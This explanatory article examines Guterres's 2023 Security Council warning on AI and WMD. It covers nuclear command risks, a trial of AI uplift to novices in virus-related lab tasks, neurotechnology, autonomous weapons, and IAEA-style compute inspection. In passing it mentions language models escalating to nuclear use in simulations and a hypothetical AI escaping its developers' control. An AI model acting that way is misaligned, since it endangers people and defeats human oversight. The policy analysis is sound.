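# António Guterres at the UN Security Council in July 2023: AI, weapons of mass destruction and the call for a UN AI body

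## What did Guterres tell the Security Council in July 2023?

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). António Guterres, Secretary-General of the UN since 2017, spoke first. He called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology (devices and methods that record or alter nervous system activity) and robotics "deeply alarming", and he welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern AI.

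The Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are its permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects ten more states for two-year terms. Under *Chapter V* of the United Nations Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Decisions on non-procedural matters need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto them. In some cases the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, according to the United Nations' *Peace and Security*.

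The Secretary-General runs the UN's administration and has no vote in the Security Council. Article 99 of the United Nations Charter, in *Chapter XV*, allows him to bring to the Council's attention any matter that he thinks may threaten peace. He may also attend its formal meetings and speak on any question before it (Sievers and Daws, 2026, *Attendance of the Secretary-General at the Security Council's closed consultations*), but the members decide how to respond. When Guterres invoked Article 99 over the war in Gaza in December 2023, the Council met two days later and thirteen members voted for a humanitarian ceasefire, but the United States vetoed it (Sievers and Daws, 2026, *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*). He did not invoke Article 99 over AI. Britain called the July 2023 meeting, and Guterres briefed the Council there.

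In UN usage, weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the three kinds covered in *Weapons of mass destruction* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In 1948, a UN commission added any future weapon of comparable destructive effect, as quoted in UNODA's *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990). Dual-use technology serves both peaceful and harmful ends. *Definition of dual-use items*, on Luxembourg's government portal Guichet.lu, gives a naturally occurring virus strain such as Ebola as an example. Of the four technologies Guterres named, only nuclear weapons are WMD. The other three, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics, are dual-use fields. Biotechnology yields vaccines and could yield biological weapons. Neither neurotechnology nor robotics is a recognised class of WMD. Guterres's sentence does not mention chemical weapons.

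### Britain's meeting

Britain held the Council's rotating presidency that month, and its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced in June that the country would host a summit on AI safety later that year. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, said in PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that his government wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI". Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, expected no resolution or other outcome in its monthly forecast, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the investor Kai-Fu Lee as the likely briefers, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke instead.

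Members had a concept note from Britain's ambassador. In *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, Woodward (2023) first described how AI could help the UN with early warning of conflict, ceasefire monitoring, mine clearance, forecasting forced displacement and detecting the spread of weapons. The dangers she listed included biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of WMD. She wrote that AI can "accelerate and exacerbate existing risks" and create new ones as it converges with other technologies.

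### The speech

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that printed books took more than fifty years to become widely available across Europe, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. He cited finance-industry estimates that AI could add $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. He described its benefits for climate monitoring, medical research, health and education, but also pointed to evidence that it can amplify bias and enable new levels of surveillance. On peace and security, he first described the UN's own use of AI to identify patterns of violence and monitor ceasefires.

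Guterres then warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI maliciously to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and that the technical and financial barriers to doing so were low. He said AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own humanitarian operations. He next discussed disinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio. He also warned of unintended harm, giving the example of social media, which was designed to connect people but is now used to undermine elections and incite violence. He mentioned malfunctioning AI systems in one sentence.

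Guterres called "the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics" "deeply alarming". In the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), this remark ends a paragraph about social media and malfunction. He gave no examples and did not explain how AI might affect a decision to launch a missile or help someone make a pathogen, or why he had chosen these four fields. He then said that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", where existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival.

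The rest of the speech concerned governance, including the proposed entity and how AI is harder to track than weapons materials. Here Guterres returned to two of his four fields, nuclear weapons and robotics, though on robotics he addressed only autonomous weapons. He urged states to agree that human control over nuclear weapons "should never be withdrawn". He also called for a binding instrument, negotiated by 2026, to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. Such weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. He asked for nothing specific on biotechnology or neurotechnology, and no other speaker that morning mentioned neurotechnology.

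Clark, who spoke next, raised the dual-use problem in biology: a system that helps people understand biology may also be one they can use to create biological weapons. He argued more broadly that developers are "building engines without understanding the science of combustion", so users discover capabilities that nobody foresaw, and subtle faults surface only after release. He wanted governments to learn to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and flaws, and he said that no standards for doing so yet existed. To his credit, Clark, a company founder, told the Council not to leave AI "solely to private-sector actors", though testing may be easier for a well-funded laboratory to accept than most other forms of oversight.

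Yi Zeng doubted that current AI is truly intelligent. He argued that it processes information without understanding it, so people should never let it make life-and-death decisions, and humans should always make the final decision on nuclear weapons. He also told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction", because AI might exploit human weaknesses and nobody has found a way to protect against that. This is consistent with his first point, since a system can cause death without understanding what death is. He suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security.

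### A risk multiplier, or a danger in itself?

The unexplained sentence on the four technologies can be read as treating AI as a risk multiplier, something that makes harm from another source more likely or worse. AI is a danger in its own right if the risk remains when that other source is removed. Without nuclear weapons, AI in a nuclear command centre would have nothing to make worse, but a very capable AI system that escaped its developers' control would still be a problem.

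Where AI increases nuclear risk, governments can respond within nuclear policy, for instance by keeping people in charge of launch decisions, as Guterres requested. Dangers that come from AI itself have no comparable established policy area, so the case for a new institution depends more on them.

Guterres's speech presents AI both as a multiplier of other dangers and as a risk in itself. His sentence on the four technologies fits the multiplier reading, but the existential risks he mentioned directly afterward don't depend on any of the four. Later he spoke of the UN's mandate to mitigate long-term global risks and added, "AI poses just such a risk." The multiplier reading also fits some of the four technologies better than others. "Interaction" can run in either direction, and robotics may make AI more dangerous by giving it physical reach. Woodward's "convergence" suggests a further case,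 in which two technologies together produce a danger that neither posed alone.

Guterres did not use the word "multiplier" in July 2023, but Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates said that AI should become a tool for peacebuilding and "not a threat multiplier". Jeffrey DeLaurentis, for the United States, said that AI could "compound threats and intensify conflicts". Neither was talking about WMD. Sharaf's examples were attacks on critical infrastructure and fabricated narratives, and DeLaurentis listed disinformation, bias, malicious cyber operations and human rights abuses. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, who chaired the meeting, said that AI could aid "the reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction" by states and non-state actors, but that it could also help to stop proliferation. Guterres came closest to the multiplier wording a year later, when he said in a message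 to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, that technologies like AI "are multiplying the danger" of nuclear use (Guterres, 2024, *Remarks from UN Secretary-General António Guterres*).

### How members received the warning

Security Council Report published a second preview, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on the eve of the meeting. It predicted that members would disagree over whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. They did, and the two sides did not correspond to those who feared AI and those who did not.

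Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, read out an opening paragraph and then disclosed that ChatGPT had written it. He then gave the day's most explicit warning about AI and WMD. Brazil had "noted with alarm" reports that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds in a matter of hours and design new pathogens, he said, and states should not allow a link between AI and nuclear weapons. Guterres had not explained how AI could help produce chemical or biological weapons, and his sentence on WMD left out chemical weapons. But França Danese also thought it "premature" to see AI primarily through a lens of peace and security. People had developed it mostly for civilian purposes, and he expected its largest effects to come from peaceful uses. He preferred the General Assembly, where all states sit, for any long-term discussion.

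Brazil did not dispute that AI can make particular weapons more dangerous, but it objected to treating all of AI as a security matter and to letting fifteen states lead the debate. Ghana also said that work on principles should not be left to the Council alone. The Council nevertheless returned to the subject with an open debate in September 2025. Speakers there described AI as a "double-edged sword" whose weaponisation could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*.

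Ecuador's delegate shared the Secretary-General's concern about "the alarming potential link between AI and nuclear weapons" and called the robotisation of conflict an existential challenge. He did not explain how the nuclear link would work, so his statement adds no evidence for the concern. Albania named the design of advanced biological weapons among the possible misuses of AI.

The larger claim, that AI might threaten humanity by itself, received less support. Albania's delegate described those who warn of a danger to civilisation as "more alarmist". Mozambique spoke of possible catastrophic outcomes, but said states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it poses an existential risk. A government could require such evidence and still accept everything Guterres said about the four technologies.

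Russia expressed the strongest doubts. Dmitry Polyanskiy said that the choice of the Council chamber "was not obvious to us". He said the British concept note gave no concrete arguments for an organic connection between AI and international peace and security, "at least not yet", and listed only a disparate set of technological trends. He said he had put the question to an AI system, and he read out its reply. The reply stated that AI can pose certain threats to peace, and then discussed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Polyanskiy concluded that the supposed general connection was "somewhat artificial" and that artificial intelligence agreed with him, although the reply clearly contradicted his conclusion.

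Polyanskiy's complaint about evidence is stronger than the example he used to support it. The concept note and Guterres's sentence both listed dangers without showing how they would come about. But Polyanskiy disputed a generic connection between AI and threats to peace, whereas Guterres had named particular technologies and França Danese had described particular routes to a weapon. Polyanskiy also said that AI's consequences depend on who controls it and for what purpose, and that the main source of danger was its "unscrupulous champions" in the West. Apart from the accusation, this is close to the multiplier reading, in which the harm starts with people and AI adds to what they can do. He argued that states should first establish what the risks are and how large, in a scientific discussion that he expected to take years.

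## Does AI make nuclear, biological, neurotechnological and robotic dangers worse?

There is more evidence about the size of these risks now than in 2023, but it is very uneven. Researchers have run a controlled laboratory trial on biology. The case that AI increases nuclear danger still rests mostly on reasoning about how warning systems and the people who use them behave. There is little evidence that neurotechnology endangers international peace.

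Guterres returned to the subject in the Council in December 2024 and September 2025. In 2024 he said that the convergence of AI with other technologies "amplifies those risks exponentially", according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). He offered no figures for this multiplier effect. In 2025 he said that AI "must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons", according to the transcript of the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He spoke about nuclear and autonomous weapons both times, but did not mention biotechnology or neurotechnology by name.

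### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and order their use. States could use AI in this system well before a launch order. In early warning, software could sort satellite and radar data and flag possible missiles. In decision support, it could estimate an opponent's intentions or rank options for a leader who has only minutes to choose. A human may still give the order, but that decision would be based on the software's output.

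The software may be wrong, because AI systems learn from examples and nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train a warning system on tests and simulations. People may also trust the software too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches, as David Hoffman reported in *The Washington Post* in 1999. That system was not AI, and a better one might not have made the mistake. But Petrov had reason to distrust a new system, and an officer who had seen a much better one be right for years might not have questioned a false alarm.

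Software that analyses sensor data in seconds could give a leader more time to deliberate. But a government that believes its rival now decides faster may feel that it has to hurry too. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum before a UN nuclear conference in December 2026 warned that AI in defence systems could leave decision-makers less time to defuse a crisis. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, had made a similar argument to the Security Council in 2025. He said that in that year's conflict with India, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, against another (United Nations). Asif represented one of the combatants, and his examples are better evidence of fast weapons than of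 AI shortening decisions.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models run simulated countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and running a simulated government differs from advising a real one. The experiment gives a reason to be careful with advice from language models, but it doesn't estimate the probability of war.

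States have agreed most readily on human control of the launch decision. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The two countries had never said this together before, according to a White House briefing archived by The American Presidency Project. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the statement did not come from any fear that either country was about to hand control to AI (Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). The statement therefore required little of either country. It also did not cover early warning and decision support, where AI seems more likely to be used.

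Guterres's position on this has shifted. In July 2023 he asked that human control over nuclear weapons never be withdrawn. In December 2024 he said of integrating AI with nuclear weapons, "We must avoid it at all costs". Read literally, that would keep AI out of early warning as well. In September 2025 he said only that any decision on using nuclear weapons "must rest with humans, not machines", which the American and Chinese leaders had already accepted.

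On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further than the two leaders. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The preamble lists shortened response windows, automation bias, malfunction, intrusion and false outputs as ways AI could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The resolution describes all of these dangers as possibilities and cites no incident. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

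The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). China, India and Pakistan abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). None of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore voted in favour, and the resolution does not bind them.

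Britain, France and the United States objected in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. Its preamble mentions benefits, but only for disarmament and its verification. The three governments also repeated their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" ought to include early warning and advice, so on paper their pledge is wider than the American-Chinese one and close to what the resolution demands. They may have objected more to the call to publish doctrine, or to UN involvement, than to the principle of human control. Washington had opposed a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions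 on Military Use of AI*.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may still offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear questions do. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more cautious, pointing to rivalry and uneven commitments. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons again called for human control and warned about AI in command systems. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their conference.

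### Biotechnology

AI could make biological weapons more dangerous in two ways. A chatbot could give an inexperienced person knowledge that once took years of training, so more people could attempt an attack. Specialised design software could also help an expert make an agent more harmful than any that exists.

Brazil's remark in July 2023 about new poisonous compounds developed in hours probably refers to design software of this kind. It matches a result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), which reported that a drug-discovery system had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and the result concerned chemical weapons, not biological ones.

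The Council has since heard opposite views on chatbots. In December 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told members there was no evidence that current AI posed a significantly greater threat than "search engines and textbooks". In September 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, warned that AI could lower the barriers to chemical and biological weapons for malicious users. Researchers can test LeCun's comparison by giving some people AI and others only an ordinary internet connection.

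Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals and safety training but no protocols.

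The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759). The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

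The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. LeCun was therefore roughly right about novices using AI as it stood in mid-2025, though the trial does not rule out a modest effect. Developers have since released much stronger models.

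Help with knowledge may change the final result less than one would expect. Suppose a project has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Two steps depend on knowledge and three on skilled handwork.

| Invented case | Calculation | Chance that the whole succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 3.1% |
| AI lifts both knowledge steps to 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 10.1% |
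| Both knowledge steps certain | 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |

AI more than triples the chance of success here, so it is literally a risk multiplier. However good its advice becomes, the hands-on steps limit that chance to 12.5%. If each hands-on step worked only one time in ten, the same AI would still more than triple the chance, but only from 0.025% to 0.081%, so a large multiplier can go with a small danger. The limit would rise if AI began to help with the hands-on steps, by coaching people through them or by running laboratory robots. Real projects are messier, since people can retry a failed step, as the participants in the trial could.

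Anthropic's 2026 assessments suggest that the trial's models are a poor guide to current ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company treated that model as having reached its lower biology threshold, which covers help with non-novel weapons. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. These thresholds guide a company's choice of safeguards, but another trial with 2026 models would be needed to measure how many novices would succeed in a laboratory.

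Governments have agreed less about AI and biology than about AI and nuclear launch. In the Bletchley Declaration, issued in November 2023 at the summit Sunak had announced, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union said they were especially concerned about risks from advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration contains no specific commitment on biological weapons.

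### Neurotechnology

Brain signals are noisy and differ from person to person, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, trained a system on about sixteen hours of brain scans from each volunteer, recorded while they listened to stories. It could reconstruct the gist of stories they heard or silently imagined. This could eventually help people who cannot speak. It also raises a concern about mental privacy, because an employer, a company or a police force might learn things a person has chosen not to say. Other devices stimulate the nervous system, and AI that adjusted the stimulation to a person's responses could in principle influence their mood or choices without their noticing.

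But in the same experiment, Tang and colleagues needed a large scanner and the cooperation of volunteers, who could defeat the system by deliberately thinking of something else. As with the handwork in biology, better software alone does not remove these obstacles, though cheap wearable sensors might reduce them.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has given neurotechnology the most attention. In November 2025 its member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to treat data from the nervous system as sensitive. It also advises against non-medical use of neurotechnology on children and warns about its use to monitor employees. The recommendation is not binding and deals much more with human rights and consumer protection than with war.

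There is little evidence that neurotechnology threatens international peace. It could conceivably be used in interrogation or to control weapons, but a serious risk to individuals is not necessarily a matter for the Security Council.

### Robotics

Until 2023, diplomats discussed military AI mostly in terms of autonomous weapons, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A remotely piloted drone needs an operator and a radio link. If software can find and attack a target by itself, jamming the link no longer stops the drone, and a few people can launch many drones at once. A fault in the software could then affect every one. Asif told the Council that AI also makes war more politically feasible, and so lowers the threshold for using force. The counterargument is that machines may aim more accurately than frightened soldiers and keep some of those soldiers out of danger.

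Reports differ on how widely autonomous weapons are used. In July 2026, UN News' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) described "killer robots" as already the norm on the battlefield. In November, the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but that there has been no widespread rollout. The Associated Press account is safer to rely on because many drones now in use still have a human pilot.

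The Associated Press described Guterres's 2026 target as a deadline for launching negotiations, but in September 2025 he spoke of "concluding a legally binding instrument by next year". In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with seven abstentions, for further work on the elements of an instrument, but it did not set his deadline. Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The following autumn 163 states supported another such resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

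The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. Before the November 2026 meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, the members agreed instead to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text. They left open whether the text will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

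Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it pessimistically. Guterres has missed his target, and the decision does not guarantee a later treaty. Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single state can block a majority. But Russia and the United States, two of the leading developers of the weapons in question, would probably not join a treaty made there.

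## How far do the regimes for weapons of mass destruction fit AI?

Guterres borrowed less from the WMD regimes than his mention of nuclear inspectors suggests. These regimes are the treaties, organisations and habits of compliance through which states govern such weapons. His three models for a new UN entity were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Only the IAEA deals with a weapon of mass destruction. He wanted the entity to help countries benefit from AI, to reduce its risks, and to "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". Of these tasks, only monitoring calls for anything like a nuclear inspectorate.

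He also listed "entry points", existing work that states could build on. These were the 2018–2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, advice from the UN's counter-terrorism office, and the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summits. None of them is a WMD regime or involves inspections. No WMD regime covers neurotechnology or robotics, so the comparison applies to at most two of his four fields.

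### How the existing bodies work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, runs safeguards: the declarations, accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. A state first declares what material it has and where. Plant operators then keep accounts, much as a warehouse does:

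material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant opens the year with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If the count is 88 kg, the 2 kg difference could be measurement error or diversion. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors visit to weigh and sample the material, seal containers and review camera footage. These accounts don't cover plants that a state never declared, as the agency learned in Iraq in 1991. Many states have therefore since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

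The inspectors report their findings to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it refers the case to the UN Security Council. The Board can also withdraw the agency's technical help, but the agency cannot enforce its findings. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declarations, and the Board referred the case the next year. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

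Chemical weapons inspections reach further into private industry. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit both. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, though none did in the convention's first 25 years. Such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it.

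The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but created no body to verify the ban. Its members agreed to exchange annual reports, but no international inspector checks them, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Governments negotiated over a verification protocol in the 1990s, and the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The United States rejected the draft in 2001.

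ICAO sets technical standards for civil aviation and audits how well each government supervises its own airlines and airports. It cannot ground an aircraft, but other countries can refuse to let a badly supervised airline land, which gives governments a strong reason to comply. The IPCC's scientists assess published climate research but do no inspections, and governments approve the summary line by line.

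| Body or treaty | What it can see | What it can decide | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Declared nuclear material and sites, and more under the additional protocol | Whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement | Nothing by itself; it refers cases to the Security Council |
| OPCW | Declared stocks and factories, and any site by challenge inspection | Whether a member has complied | It can suspend a member's rights and refer grave cases to the UN |
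| Biological Weapons Convention | What members choose to report | Only what members agree at their conferences | Nothing; members can complain to the Security Council |
| ICAO | How governments supervise aviation | Standards and audit findings | Nothing directly; other states can refuse flights |
| IPCC | Published research | The content of its assessments | Nothing |

### The argument by analogy

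The case for an "IAEA for AI" depends on three claims: that AI, like nuclear technology, is dual-use and potentially catastrophic, that outsiders can detect its dangerous uses, and that states agree enough about the danger to let inspectors in.

The claim that AI poses dangers similar to those of weapons of mass destruction is the easiest to accept. It is a reason to want inspection, but it doesn't show that inspection would work. Biology is also dual-use and potentially catastrophic, yet the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Peaceful and harmful AI are even harder to tell apart. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and noted the common objection that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear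 weapons are a narrow class of military technology.

Guterres told the Council why detection would be difficult. He said AI differs from the older technologies in three ways: powerful models are already widely available to the public, AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and private companies lead the field.

An agency would have to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. After that, anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and no inspector can recall the copies.

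The lack of a trace is a bigger problem, because safeguards rely on accounting for material. If someone steals 2 kg of plutonium, the plant's stock is 2 kg short, but if someone copies a model, the original stays in place and nothing is missing. Guterres contrasted AI here with nuclear material and with chemical and biological agents, but biological agents are more like AI than he suggested. A pathogen also copies itself, and a stolen sample may be too small for anyone to miss.

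The fact that private companies lead AI development seems a smaller obstacle. The OPCW already inspects privately owned factories, because the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each government to pass laws that bind the companies on its territory. But companies can help block a treaty, as the drug industry's lobbying shows. Guterres also described a "huge skills gap" around AI in governments, so an inspectorate would probably have to recruit from the companies it inspected, or learn from them.

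Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has defended the comparison in the most detail. He proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would spread the benefits of a technology and check that nobody misuses it. He answers published criticisms that states do not agree on the risks of AI, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA itself has failed.

On the first, Belfield finds "a remarkable degree of agreement amongst the key states" that the most advanced AI could threaten national security. He concedes that scientists have no consensus about future models, and expects government testing to supply the evidence. This is only a partial answer, because states can agree that a danger exists without agreeing to inspection. The Soviet Union did not doubt that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but its objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years.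 Belfield himself thinks that an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. Such an agency could not inspect China, one of the two leading countries in AI.

China might see it much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises. They argue that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons spreading further. They see no comparable understanding on AI yet.

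Belfield disputes the claim that the IAEA failed, saying that most assessments credit the agency with building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. His critics mostly mean that it failed at enforcement. North Korea supports both sides, because inspectors detected the problem but nobody stopped the country from building a bomb. Belfield also points out that the agency's first safeguards were narrow and that its model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding by his count. He offers this as a reason for patience, but the delay may weaken his case, since nothing like ChatGPT existed thirteen years before 2026 and several works in Hatz's review warn that AI develops faster than institutions respond.

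Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on more modest grounds. She argues that even where the two technologies differ, nuclear history offers concepts for thinking about rivalry, examples of what fails, and precedents that make radical proposals easier to discuss. Many of the works she reviewed propose combining functions from several bodies instead of copying one. That suits Guterres's list, since his three models have little in common. But combining the IPCC with ICAO would not solve the detection problem, because neither sends inspectors to look for what a government wants to hide.

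### Inspecting computing power

Belfield responds to the remaining criticism, that software is intangible, by proposing to inspect how developers make a model, because the finished product is easy to hide. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and months of work, which he compares to enriching uranium. A chip, like a kilogram of uranium, can only be in one place at a time, so inspectors can keep track of chips in the same way. Many steps in producing advanced AI chips also depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

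In Belfield's scheme, each advanced chip would have a unique ID number, and sellers would log every transfer in a registry. Auditors would check random samples. They could also test a chip's location remotely by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply, because a signal from farther away takes longer to arrive. Data centres would report large training runs, and inspectors might eventually visit to check the equipment for tampering. To make countries take part, Belfield borrows from the NPT, which allows nuclear exports only to states that accept safeguards. Participating governments would not sell large quantities of advanced chips to a country that failed the agency's standards.

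Some limits are already well known. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, leading advocates of governing AI through computing power, who point out that chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they emit no radiation. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that published model weights could undermine controls on hardware.

An inspector can test a sample of uranium to see how far it has been enriched, but can't tell from a chip's location what it is being used for, because the same chips train new models, run experiments and answer customers' questions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses a limit on AI development should count. They would rather count too much than too little, since companies could relabel their work to escape the limit. They note that the simplest rule would be to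 count everything an AI company does.

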